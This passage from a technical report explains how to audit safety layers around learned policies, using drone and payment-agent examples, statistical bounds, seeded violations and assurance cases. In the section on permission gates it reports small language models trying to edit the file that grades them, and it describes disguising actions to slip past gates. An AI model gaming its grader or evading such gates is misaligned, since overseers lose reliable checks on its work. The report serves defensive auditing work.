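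By the zero-failure bound, an operator needs about three million hours without a breach to show, from operation alone, that breaches occur less than once per million hours. At 500 flights of 20 minutes a month, that would take 1,500 years. A single breach raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives an example that requires 4.61 million hours, the amount needed for 99% confidence in the same failure rate. It concludes that testing for millions of hours strains plausibility.

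Evidence gathered before the flights can reduce the total. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many fatality-free miles would show that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. The classical calculation, which ignores prior evidence, gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

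The same method works for the drone. Suppose the auditor is 90% sure, before any flights, that the breach rate is at most one per hundred million hours. Nobody knows what the rate is if that belief is wrong, so Zhao and colleagues assume the least favourable possibility. Here it is a rate just above one per million hours, which fails the claim but produces as few breaches as a failing rate can. After n hours without a breach, the auditor's confidence in the claim is at least

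0.9e^(−n/10⁸) / (0.9e^(−n/10⁸) + 0.1e^(−n/10⁶)).

This reaches 95% at about 755,000 hours, a quarter of the classical figure. With a prior confidence of 10%, it takes 5.2 million hours.

Classical confidence measures how rarely an unsafe drone would produce such a clean record. Bayesian confidence is the probability that the drone meets the claim, given what the auditor believed beforehand. That prior belief needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems simple enough to verify by conventional methods, which is a good argument for having a governance layer. The auditor cannot base the 90% on confidence in the learned policy, because the audit does not rely on it.

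A company can also start with a smaller claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had flown over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand. It argues that regulators initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of a small fleet's operation, not in the whole life of the aircraft type. If those months pass without a failure, the added experience supports a claim about the next six months and a larger fleet. The drone operator could do the same, starting with a few drones over farmland.

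### Why similar tests count for less

All these limits assume independent trials. The 500 flights produced six million decisions, but two decisions a tenth of a second apart share the same weather, load and altimeter. If the six million decisions were independent, a month without a breach would put the breach rate below one in two million decisions. Counting flights instead is safer and gives a limit of 3/500, or 0.6% per flight. Even that limit may be too low if all 500 flights took place in the same calm fortnight.

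Test sets have the same problem when somebody writes a few templates and generates variations. Suppose 300 test payments come from 30 templates with ten variations each. If the engine handles all the variations of a template alike, the auditor has 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%, not 1%. For partial correlation, survey statisticians use a rough correction in which n cases in groups of m, with correlation ρ within a group, are worth

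n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 payments are worth about 55, and the limit is about 5.5%.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues generated their 60,000 synthetic cases in 30 separate batches and calculated confidence intervals from the differences between batches, because the cases were not independent draws from real use.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to expect failures to cluster. A system may enter a region of inputs that it handles badly and stay there, as a drone might in turbulence. A first failure may also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. Salako and Zhao describe this clustering using x, the probability that any one run fails, and λ, the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. The runs are independent if λ = x, and failures come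 in bursts if λ is larger.

An assessor who suspects such clustering can lose confidence as the clean record grows. In one of their examples, the assessor starts 75% sure that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Confidence rises with each clean test at first, but later falls. A long clean record could come from a reliable system, or from an unreliable one if the tests were unusually easy or the checker missed the failures.

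The decline does not occur if the system might have no faults, but confidence may still stop short of what the auditor needs. Suppose an auditor is 70% sure that a simple rule engine is free of faults and sees a 10% chance that the tests are positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the confidence the auditor can justify levels off at about 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. To reach 95%, the auditor has to reduce the 10% chance of correlation to below 3.7%, which takes a different kind of evidence, such as harder tests and proof that the checker notices failures.

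### A supervisor that never intervened

*Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026), a September preprint, provides a small example of how hard such numbers are to interpret. It presents REGLLM, software for testing agents that answer questions about financial regulation. The agent can look up rules in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, cite them, answer the question, or refer it to a qualified person. A deterministic supervisor outside the agent blocks any answer that cites no rule and refers the question instead. Other triggers force a referral when a question seems outside the agent's competence.

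Sarkar first tried the supervisor on a deliberately weak agent with 12 questions. The share of unsafe actions fell from 0.33 to 0.08, or from four questions to one. The 95% intervals, about 10% to 65% for four in 12 and about 0.2% to 38% for one in 12, overlap widely. The evidence is somewhat stronger than this overlap suggests, because both runs used the same questions and the supervisor did stop three unsafe actions. But the result is weak evidence of how often the supervisor would help with other questions. The agent succeeded on only three of the 12 questions with the supervisor on, up from one without it.

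Referral recall rose from 0 to 0.67. A quarter of the questions were meant for a person, so probably two out of three of those were referred, which gives an interval from about 9% to 99%.

Sarkar then ran two trials with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, each on eight questions. The supervisor did not intervene in either trial. The trials used the same code, questions, random seed and settings on different rented machines, yet the untrained model's recall was 1.0 in one and 0.5 in the other. Two of the eight questions were meant for a person, so this is a difference of one question. Additional training on answer quality seemed to lower recall from 1.0 to 0.5 in the first trial and raise it from 0.5 to 1.0 in the second. Sarkar did not fix every software version and suspects that small differences in the versions or in the order of calculations caused the discrepancy.

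Sarkar deserves credit for treating this instability as the preprint's main result and for warning that pilots this small cannot distinguish the effect of training from noise. A larger sample from the same source would fix only part of the problem, because the questions came from a handful of templates and Sarkar wrote the answer key without a compliance expert.

The supervisor's main check blocked nothing because the language model cited a rule in every answer it gave. When the model failed to refer a question it should have, it rarely reached a final answer for the supervisor to inspect. The supervisor was working, but its main check did not cover this kind of failure.

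The citation check may even have been too easy to satisfy. The untrained model scored only 0.50 and 0.38 on citation validity, the share of cited rules that exist. Unless unfinished questions lowered those scores, the model cited rules that do not exist, and a check that tests only for the presence of a citation would accept them.

### Seeding violations

If a governance layer reports no interventions for a month, the learning system's policy may be good, the month may have included few difficult situations, or the monitor may be broken. The log looks the same in all three cases. The auditor can check whether the monitor works by seeding violations, feeding the layer proposals it should stop and counting how many it does.

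The auditor puts the seeds in where the policy's own proposals enter. If they get through, the monitor is dead or its rules are too narrow. If the layer stops them, the auditor then runs a bad substitute policy in the same conditions as the real one:

| Explanation | Seeded violations | Bad policy in the same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dead monitor | Get through | Breaches the limit without interventions |
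| Easy test | Stopped | Few or no interventions |
| Good policy | Stopped | Many interventions |

One seeded violation for REGLLM's supervisor would be an answer with no citation, and Sarkar's harness already includes tasks of this kind. Another would be an answer that cites an invented rule.

If an auditor plants ten violations and the layer stops them all, the auditor can only say with 95% confidence that the layer stops at least 74% of such violations. With 59 planted violations and no misses, that lower bound rises to 95%, and with about 300 it rises to 99%.

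Seeding also makes the absence of interventions informative. Suppose the engine stops 90% of seeds and reports no genuine violations all month. If two had occurred, the engine would have had a 1% chance (0.1²) of missing both, so there was probably at most one. This assumes that real violations are about as hard to detect as the seeds and that the engine misses them independently. An engine that cannot recognise forged invoices will miss every one, and seeds without a forged invoice will not reveal that weakness.

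Someone other than the author of the rules should therefore write the seeds, and many of them should be subtle. A payment to an account removed from the approved list an hour earlier is a better test than a million-euro payment to an unknown account, which tests very little. The auditor needs a separate, secret list of the seeds to remove them from the monthly figures, and the seeds must be harmless if they succeed. The accounts agent's seeds can pay into a test account that the company owns. The drone's seeds should be limited to bench tests or flights with a lowered ceiling.

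The people who handle referrals also need to be tested with seeded cases. If the finance director approves eight of ten seeded payments that anyone should have rejected, the 98% referral recall in July provides much less protection than it seems to.

The auditor can also deliberately break controls in the layer to check whether the tests would notice. In experiments by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, removing deny precedence caused many false allows, but the success rate of attacks, measured separately on cases with tampered inputs, stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero when they removed the human-review gate, which caused false allows in 8.9% of all cases, or the replay of older rule versions, which caused them in 6.7%. A company that tested its layer only with those attacks could lose any of the three controls and still get a perfect score.

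### Intervention counts as a measure of safety

Zhao and colleagues argue that disengagements, the moments when control passes from a self-driving car's software to its human supervisor, are the wrong measure of safety. Companies that test these cars have long counted disengagements, which are appealing as a measure because they are far more frequent than crashes. But a nervous supervisor may take over when nothing is wrong, and a dangerous moment that neither the car nor the supervisor notices may pass without consequences and never be counted. As the software improves, supervisors may also pay less attention or trust it too much, so disengagements can fall because of worse supervision as well as better software. A company under pressure to reduce the count may find ways to do so without making the car safer.

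California dropped the measure in the rules it adopted in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. They also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles, and miles travelled, which allow rates to be calculated.

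Commenters had asked for the new count to avoid reporting routine events, and it should be more relevant. But someone has to judge whether each takeover followed a system failure, and a company that makes this judgement itself has a reason to leave out takeovers that should count. An auditor could draw a random sample of the takeovers the company left out and classify them again.

Interpreting a governance layer's interventions requires the same caution. If the drone's blocked climbs fall from 42 to 20 a month, the policy may have improved, the routes may have changed, or an engineer may have raised the trigger height. Dividing by flight hours removes only the effect of flying less. Dividing by opportunities, such as the times the drone came within 20 m of its ceiling, is more useful. If there were 420 in the first month and 200 in the second, the layer intervened in 10% of cases in both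 months, and the fall came from the routes.

### Safety and usefulness together

An engine that refers every payment to a person makes no false allows and has a referral recall of 100%. In VeriWeave's comparison, role-based access control, which decides by job role, came close to this. It made no false allows in the 150 scenarios, but it wrongly referred 114 of them to a person.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that make this trick visible. Safety gain is how much hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is how much remains, and availability cost is how much useful work the system loses. They calculate each by comparing average scores for safety, S, or for progress with the task, M:

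- safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)
- residual hazard = S(perfect decisions) − S(with monitor)
- availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The first two always add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In July, the accounts agent proposed 300 payments that should not have gone straight through. If every such payment counts as one unit of hazard, every needlessly delayed payment as one unit of lost work, and people decide all the referrals correctly, the totals are:

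| Layer | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| The company's engine | 294 | 6 | 485 |
| Refer everything | 300 | 0 | 9,700 |

Referring everything removes the last six units of hazard at a cost of another 9,215 delayed payments.

Guerin and colleagues point out that most evaluations of classifiers implicitly treat every error as equally harmful. Their own scores can weight errors differently. Suppose the six false allows were payments of €20,000 each, and the other 294 bad payments came to €30,000 in total. The engine would have stopped 98% of the bad payments but only 20% of their total value.

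A needless intervention can also reduce safety. If a false alarm makes the layer land the drone on a road, the layer's safety gain falls and can become negative. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a car's perception system. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) applies them to monitors for language models and also measures how long each check takes.

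Safety gain depends on the policy as well as the layer. Guerin and colleagues stress that their results hold only for the model and conditions they tested. If the policy were perfect, even the best layer would have no hazard to remove, and the safety gain would be zero. To get a result that depends less on the policy, the auditor should measure both the share of seeded violations that the layer stops and the share of a fixed set of harmless proposals that it lets through.

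A usable claim gives an upper limit for both error rates. If July's payments were independent and typical, the company could state, with 95% confidence in each figure, that its engine permits fewer than 4% of the payments it should stop and needlessly refers fewer than 6% of the harmless ones.

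## What to audit again after retraining or a rule change

A company that pays for a separate audit hopes to retrain its policy every month without paying for another. None of the four premises in the audit's argument depends on how the policy chooses its actions, so the argument can still hold after retraining. But if some of the evidence for a premise came from observing a particular policy, the auditor has to collect that evidence again for the next one. Other changes, such as a new sensor, affect the premises directly.

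### Which premises survive which changes

| Change | Every action passes through the layer | The facts are accurate | The rules exclude the hazards | The fallback is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Still holds if the policy has no new access | Still holds unless the policy supplies the facts | A proof for all proposals still holds, but a measured miss rate needs new tests | Still holds if it works from every state the layer allows |
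| New sensor model | Check for new connections | Repeat | Recalculate the margins | Repeat if the fallback uses the sensor |
| New tool | Repeat | Check the facts its rules need | Repeat, including combinations with old tools | Design and test one for the new tool |
| Edited rule | Check that the approved version is running | Check any fact the rule did not use before | Repeat | Check any new situation that triggers it |
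| Wider operating area | Still holds if the equipment is the same | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

Suppose the drone's operator buys altimeters with an error of up to 3 m instead of 2 m. With the extra metre for changes in air pressure, the total height error grows from 3 m to 4 m. The margin below the ceiling therefore grows from 10 m to 11 m, and recovery must start at 109 m. A wider operating area can matter more. On a windy coast where the air rises at 2 m/s, a drone with the old altimeter could gain height at 7 m/s, and its margin becomes

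7 × 0.4 + 7²/(2 × 2.5) + 3 = 15.6 m.

A new tool can invalidate earlier audits of existing tools. For example, a tool for correcting supplier records would let the accounts agent redirect an approved supplier's payments.

*Controlled Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a preprint, includes a small test of fixed rules around a changing policy. Several simulated agents trained a shared policy over 20 rounds, and the governed system broke no rules on a set of benchmark states. This result is weaker than it sounds because the governance layer had very little to correct by the end. Its average correction was then only 0.033, compared with more than 10 in the preprint's main experiment.

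In the main experiment, policies without a layer broke a rule at every step. A layer that replaced each bad action with a safe fallback reduced this to 3.3% of steps. A layer that tried to move each bad action to the nearest permitted action left violations in 83% of steps. A layer that looks perfect with an easy policy may therefore do badly with a harder one.

### How an unchanged layer can become less safe

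If a layer occasionally misses an unsafe proposal, the rate of breaches depends on how many unsafe proposals it receives. Suppose the drone's layer misses one in 10,000. The old policy made two unsafe proposals per 1,000 flight hours, and the retrained one, which training has rewarded for faster deliveries, makes 200:

- old policy: 2/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ breaches per hour
- new policy: 200/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ breaches per hour

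The operator's claim of less than one breach per million hours was true with the old policy. The rate with the new policy is 20 times that limit, even though the governance layer hasn't changed.

The audit should therefore state how many unsafe proposals per hour the layer can receive before the claim fails. Here the limit is 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁴ = 0.01 per hour, or 10 per 1,000 hours. The company can test each new policy against this limit in simulation. If a policy makes four or fewer unsafe proposals in 1,000 hours, its rate is below about 9.2 per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. A policy as good as the old one would pass this test about 95% of the time. Testing the breach claim directly would take three million hours.

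This shortcut works only if the layer still misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, and retraining can change that rate too, because it is an average over many kinds of proposal. Suppose the layer stops every unsafe climb except a slow one that begins while the altimeter is lagging, and one in 10,000 of the old policy's unsafe proposals was of this kind. If the layer is active during training, blocked proposals bring the policy no reward, while those that slip through may lead to a faster delivery. The policy can therefore learn to make more of the proposals that slip through, without anyone intending it.

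If the policy still makes only two unsafe proposals per 1,000 hours but one in 100 of them now falls into the gap, the breach rate is again 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is hard to detect from the log because the number of interventions hardly changes. If the policy makes 200 unsafe proposals per 1,000 hours and the same share falls into the gap, the drone breaks its limit about once every 500 hours.

After retraining, the auditor should measure the miss rate again with new seeded violations and run a systematic search that starts from the new policy's proposals. The company must keep these tests out of the training data, or the next policy may learn to pass them. A guarantee like that of Wan and colleagues does not depend on which actions the new policy prefers, because it limits the chance that the permitted set contains any unsafe action.

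### Training with a shield and then removing it

Engineers often train a robot with its shield switched on so it does not crash while learning. Later they may want to remove the shield, for instance to save computing time. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) studies robots that share a space while a central filter corrects their commands. With 20 robots, the filter took 16.9 ms for each set of commands, a third of the time available.

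When Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy with the filter using soft actor-critic, a standard method, and then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of test episodes. They give two reasons. First, if a drone at 115 m proposes a fast climb and the filter makes it fly level instead, the training method credits the proposed climb with the good result. Second, the filter keeps the drone away from dangerous states during training, so the policy never learns how to get out of them.

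In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with several kinds of run-time assurance, or none, and evaluated each agent with the protection on and off. They conclude that training with run-time assurance "always runs the risk of forming dependence". They also reran earlier studies that claimed advantages for safe training methods, and almost all the advantages disappeared once every method had the same starting conditions and equally careful tuning.

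It is fine for a policy to depend on its shield as long as the shield stays on, and the shield may even help the policy learn. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), disabling the shield and its accompanying training penalty roughly doubled a measure of how far a simulated cart and pole strayed from their target state, and tripled it for a quadrotor. The dependence becomes dangerous when an operating mode, a cheaper version of the drone or a maintenance setting leaves the shield out.

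Gadipudi and colleagues also offer a way to train for that case. Their policy learns only from the corrected actions that the robots carried out, and it copies the filter's outputs in artificial near-collisions. Robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, a large improvement on 98%. However, the episodes cover six settings with three random seeds each. If each seed produced its own policy, each policy was tested in only 100 episodes, and its true collision rate could be almost 3%. Versions that observed the whole scene did worse, with collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes.

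The proof guarantees a limit on the chance of a collision only if the situations used in training cover those the robots meet in service. Because this guarantee concerns the learned policy, a company that removes the shield can no longer rely on an audit separate from the learning system.

### Permissions that cannot grow as the agent learns

Some agents keep learning after deployment, so there is no retraining date on which to repeat a test. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing the agent's permissions while everything else about it changes. The operator writes down the agent's purpose, its prohibitions and the most it may ever do, and the system computes a hash of this document at every startup. A gate identifies the effect of each proposed action, such as "changes a test file", and permits the action only if the operator has granted that effect. The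 agent can tighten its own limits, but loosening them requires the operator's signature and changes the hash.

The main assumption is that the learning parts of the agent cannot write to the document, the gate or the store of signatures. Qin and colleagues prove that, over n decisions,

P(any action exceeds the granted authority) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

The first term is the chance that the gate is wrong about the effect of at least one action. The second is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and the third is the chance that someone forges or swaps the document behind the hash. The proof is that every action that runs has passed the gate, and learning cannot change the gate, so an action can exceed the limits only through one of these three failures. An agent that has learned a completely wrong idea of its limits may waste time on proposals that the gate rejects, but it gains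 no authority.

The theorem does not solve the problem of the drone's gap, because it needs a value of δ_A(n) that holds for whatever the agent proposes. An error rate measured on last month's proposals does not guarantee this. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can build a gate that correctly judges every program, so they restrict the agent to actions whose effects software can follow.

Under a second theorem, the agent can add any number of skills, provided the gate also checks their combined effects, such as data flowing from a secret file to the network. Adding an 18th tool to an agent with 17 creates 17 new pairs to check.

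Qin and colleagues attacked four versions of the gate with 32 attempts to cause a forbidden effect, such as changing the file that grades the agent or altering the log. They disguised each of four effects in eight ways:

| How the gate judges an action | Attacks permitted |
|---|---|
| By its name or stated purpose | 75% |
| By searching its text for forbidden terms | 50% |
| By working out which file it names | 25% |
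| By also watching which file it opens | 0% |

The ranking of the gates is convincing, but the fourth gate's record of zero misses is less so. Each disguise had the same result for all four effects, so the test is closer to eight trials than 32. Eight trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 31%. The fourth gate was also built after the disguises that beat the third were known. It checks only files opened within the agent's own process, so a tool that starts a separate program would need a wider check.

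In another experiment, two small language models had to repair faulty code while receiving repeated messages that it still failed. In 27% and 31% of runs without a gate, they tried to edit the file that graded them. The rate varied by task, from zero for both models on some tasks to all 12 runs on each model's hardest task. The gate blocked every attempt, but the variation between tasks shows that a change of workload alone can greatly increase the number of forbidden proposals, even without retraining.

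### Teaching the limits or testing behaviour instead

Qin and colleagues tested a simpler alternative to the gate, which is to teach the agent its limits. They had three small models write a general rule from their own past refusals and then gave them new tasks. Forbidden proposals fell from 34% to none for one model, from 43% to 26% for another and from 55% to 43% for the third. But attaching the wrong reasons to the refusals worked just as well or better, so the models had apparently learned to be cautious in general rather than to follow the operator's particular rule. With only seven new tasks per model, none of the improvements was statistically significant.

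Two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no mistakes in a related test whether or not they had been taught a rule, so the test was too easy to show whether teaching helps them.

Behavioural testing has a different weakness in that it can miss a replaced model. Qin and colleagues gave the same two models 24 multiple-choice questions about acceptable actions. Both answered every question correctly, so the test could not reveal that someone had replaced one model with the other. The correct answer was always option A, so a model that always chose A would also have scored perfectly. A better test might tell the two apart, but as Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals*, any fixed set of questions covers only the behaviour it asks about.

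These experiments are weak evidence that neither method can replace enforcement, and they come from researchers who built a system of this kind. The conclusion holds anyway, because good behaviour in n tests gives an auditor only the zero-failure bound. Teaching is still worthwhile alongside a gate, because if it halves the number of unsafe proposals and the miss rate stays the same, breaches also halve.

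*Governable Individuals* applies the same scheme to robots. It requires a signature for new authority, a new kind of effect, a new robot body or a new model supplier, but not for ordinary learning or new skills that stay within the limits. For example, a robot may learn to grip lower on a shelf that flexes, but it may not adopt a rule to override its grip limits when uncertain.

The supplier is on the list because a company may not know when its policy has changed. Suppliers increasingly run robot models on their own servers and can replace a model without changing its name. An auditor who cannot find out which version was running should rely only on evidence that holds for any policy.

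### Recalculating a boundary from new data

As engineers collect more data, they may want to enlarge the region in which a shield lets the policy act freely. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), the system calculates a new region from one set of data and tests it on another before using it. The second set must come from separate runs under a fixed policy. If engineers adjust a boundary until it passes on the same data, passing is weak evidence that the boundary will hold on new flights.

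Errors add up over repeated updates, even when each test uses fresh data. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting an unsafe boundary, and the engineers test 20 unsafe boundaries independently, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the error rate of each test must be no more than about 0.25%.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. For each of two learning methods, all 30 training runs were free of violations with the shield, compared with 9 of 30 without it. This comparison does not show how much the separate test data contributed. Their procedure also has an optional setting that accepts a new region only if it contains all of the old one. An auditor should object to that setting, because new data may show that the old region was too large.

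### Changing a payment rule

Suppose the company wants to raise the accounts agent's limit from €1,000 to €1,500. It first replays July's 10,000 requests under the new rules and compares the decisions:

| Decision in July | New rules permit | New rules refer | New rules block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 9,221 | 0 | 0 |
| Referred | 310 | 374 | 0 |
| Blocked | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Someone should read all 310 changed decisions, because each one removes a human check. Suppose the accountant's earlier review found that 301 of these payments were harmless, eight needed a person's judgement and one should never have gone out. False reviews would fall from 485 to 184, or from 5% to 1.9% of harmless payments. False allows would rise from six to 15, or from 2% to 5% of the payments that the engine should stop. The company has to decide whether the drop in false reviews justifies the nine extra false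 allows, and the answer may depend on the size of those nine payments.

An empty list of changed decisions can also reveal a mistake. If an administrator raises the limit in rule 1 but forgets to update rule 2, which refers everything above €1,000, no decisions change, because referral outranks permission.

The auditor should also replay July's payments in order and recalculate each supplier's 30-day total after every decision, because the recorded totals may differ from those the new rules would have produced. If the finance director rejected some of the nine bad payments, they did not count towards the recorded totals. Under the new rules they would have gone through, and later payments to those suppliers might have crossed the €5,000 limit in rule 6. An SMT solver can then look for payments that the new rules permit and the old ones did not, including kinds that nobody requested in July.

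Next, the company runs the new rules in shadow mode for a few weeks while the old ones stay in force. This can reveal problems with new suppliers or missing data, but not how the agent will behave once payments of €1,400 go through without review. It is therefore sensible to apply the new rules to a few suppliers first and watch the log.

A named person then approves the change. In *Governed Individuation*, the operator's signature covers the old and new versions, the reason, the time and a single-use number, so nobody can reuse the approval for another change. Qin and colleagues warn in *Governable Individuals* that people who must sign too often will stop reading what they sign. They suggest a lighter procedure for routine changes within pre-approved limits.

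The company keeps the old rules so that auditors can replay old decisions and engineers can restore the rules if the new ones cause trouble. Restoring them is also a rule change. If rule set 15 closed a gap that had let forged invoices through, restoring rule set 14 reopens it. The person who approves the return should see the same list of changed decisions.

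## Presenting the evidence to safety reviewers

The reviewer who decides whether the drone may fly cannot repeat the whole audit, so the operator presents an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence, with its assumptions made explicit. A good reviewer then tries to find flaws in the argument.

### An assurance case for the drone

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a digital model of UK airspace, starts its case with a goal claim and a description of the context, then supports the goal with more specific claims, evidence and written justifications. One of its sample goals, that a system is "sufficiently safe for its use case", is too vague to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for a top claim that identifies the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has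 authority over what, and the acceptable risk.

For the drone, the top claim might be: "On the approved farmland routes, with wind of at most 10 m/s at take-off, a drone running rule set 9 rises more than 120 m above the ground less than once per million flight hours." This claim doesn't name a version of the learned policy. The operator can leave the version out only if none of the evidence depends on which policy was flying, so the reviewer should check each piece of evidence for that dependence.

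The four premises of the audit become the sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every motor command passes through a layer that the policy cannot alter | List of routes, bench test with the layer shut down, file hashes | Nobody connects anything to the maintenance port between inspections | A motor command that did not come through the layer |
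| The altimeter is within 3 m of the true height, or the drone lands | Comparison with an independent instrument, injected sensor faults | The altimeter develops a fault at most once in 10,000 hours | A larger error that does not trigger a landing |
| Recovery starts early enough | Calculation of the 110 m trigger, systematic search in simulation | The drone never gains height faster than 5 m/s, even in rising air | A recorded climb at 6 m/s |
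| Levelling off and descending works in all permitted conditions | Flight test with a lowered ceiling, test of the fallback before each flight | The motors and propellers are intact | An intervention after which the drone keeps climbing |

The operator should fill in the last column before seeing the results, while it is still easy to be honest about what would count as failure.

Assumptions need monitoring after approval. In the second issue of a concept paper, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asks applicants to define target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that design assumptions hold. The drones fly about 2,000 hours a year. If the assumed rate of one altimeter fault in 10,000 hours is correct, the operator should expect 0.2 faults a year, and the chance of two or more in one year is less than 2%. Two faults in a year would therefore be a sensible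 threshold for suspending the claim and investigating.

### How a reviewer attacks it

A reviewer might first question the words "above the ground". A barometric altimeter measures height from the take-off point. If the drone takes off from a hill and crosses a valley 30 m lower, a reading of 100 m means that it is 130 m above the ground, although it has obeyed every rule. Tests over a flat airfield would never reveal this. The operator could add a terrain map to the layer's facts and the map's error to the safety margin. It would be easier to limit the claim to routes where the ground never falls below the take-off point.

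Next, the reviewer compares numbers across rows. The margin below the ceiling allows for a height error of 3 m, but rule L2 lands the drone only if its two height sensors differ by more than 5 m. Suppose the second sensor can read 2 m too low. The altimeter could then read 7 m too low without triggering L2. Recovery would start at a true height of 117 m, and the drone would climb another 7 m while it reacted and slowed down, reaching 124 m.

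Tightening L2 would be a poor fix, because two healthy sensors with errors of 3 m and 2 m can already differ by 5 m, and the drone would keep landing for no reason. Lowering the trigger to 106 m is better. That creates rule set 10, so engineers must put the new version in the claim and repeat the flight test. The injected faults should also include small errors, because engineers would have missed this problem if they had only frozen the altimeter or made it read zero.

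The fallback has a less obvious weakness. Last month it took over 42 times in 167 flight hours, or about 0.25 times an hour. The circuit that levels off the drone fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If mechanics test it before each 20-minute flight, a fault goes unnoticed for ten minutes on average, so the chance that the circuit is broken when needed is

(1/6)/10,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

If every intervention prevented a breach, the drone would exceed its ceiling because of broken circuits at a rate of

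0.25 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is four times what the top claim allows.

One possible reply is for the operator to simulate the 42 climbs without the fallback and count how many would have passed 120 m. If only two would have, the estimated rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But that count depends on how this particular policy flies, so the operator would have to name the policy in the claim and repeat the simulation after retraining.

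The other reply is to add a self-test of the circuit every 20 seconds in flight, and a way to land without the circuit if it fails. A fault would then go unnoticed for ten seconds on average, and the rate would fall to about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A new policy could trigger the fallback ten times as often without using up the allowance. This costs more at first, but the operator can keep the evidence when it retrains the policy.

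The same allowance also has to cover failures caused by altimeter faults. After 300 injected faults with no failure, the operator can only conclude that altimeter faults cause fewer than one failure per million hours, which is the entire allowance. If 3,000 injected faults produced no failure, that upper bound would fall to one per ten million hours.

Finally, the reviewer looks for evidence that appears under several sub-claims but comes from one source. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common-cause failure. If the flight test measured the drone's peak height with its own altimeter, and that altimeter lags in fast climbs, both the trigger and the fallback would look better than they are. The operator should repeat the test with an independent tracker.

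An adequate reply to any of these attacks changes the design, adds evidence or narrows the claim. Pointing to 500 flights without a breach would not be adequate, because those flights total only 167 hours. By the zero-failure bound, that shows only that breaches happen less often than about once every 56 hours.

### Who may audit

Functional-safety standards specify how independent an assessor must be from the developers. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, an independent person may be enough for the least demanding functions, an independent department is the intermediate level, and the most demanding functions require an independent organisation.

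ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, has a similar scale. At level I1, the assessor must be a different person from the developer. At I2, the assessor must come from another team and report to a different direct superior. At I3, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. Safety assessments of the most demanding vehicle functions require I3. Independence in release authority is important because an auditor is not very independent if their manager receives a bonus for launching on time, even if neither of them wrote any code.

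*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) goes further and calls for a third-party institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. That is a reasonable aim for a public certificate, but taken literally it could exclude most people with enough experience to find a fault in a rule engine, and nearly every paid auditor depends on the industry's fees. Managing the conflict may be more practical. The company can agree to a fixed fee, payable whatever the auditor finds, and the auditor can disclose earlier work for the company, though nobody should audit rules they helped to write.

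A company could also hire three auditors and show only the most favourable report. The reviewer should ask for every audit the company commissioned, including unfinished ones.

An independent auditor can do little without access to evidence. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they can review directly. For the drone, the auditor needs the rules and their history, the raw logs with the keys for checking them, the motor controller's own record, and time on a test rig with a substitute policy that the auditor chooses. The company can provide all of this without handing over the trained policy, which is probably its most valuable secret, so it can't use the common excuse that an audit would expose that secret.

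### The Cruise crash

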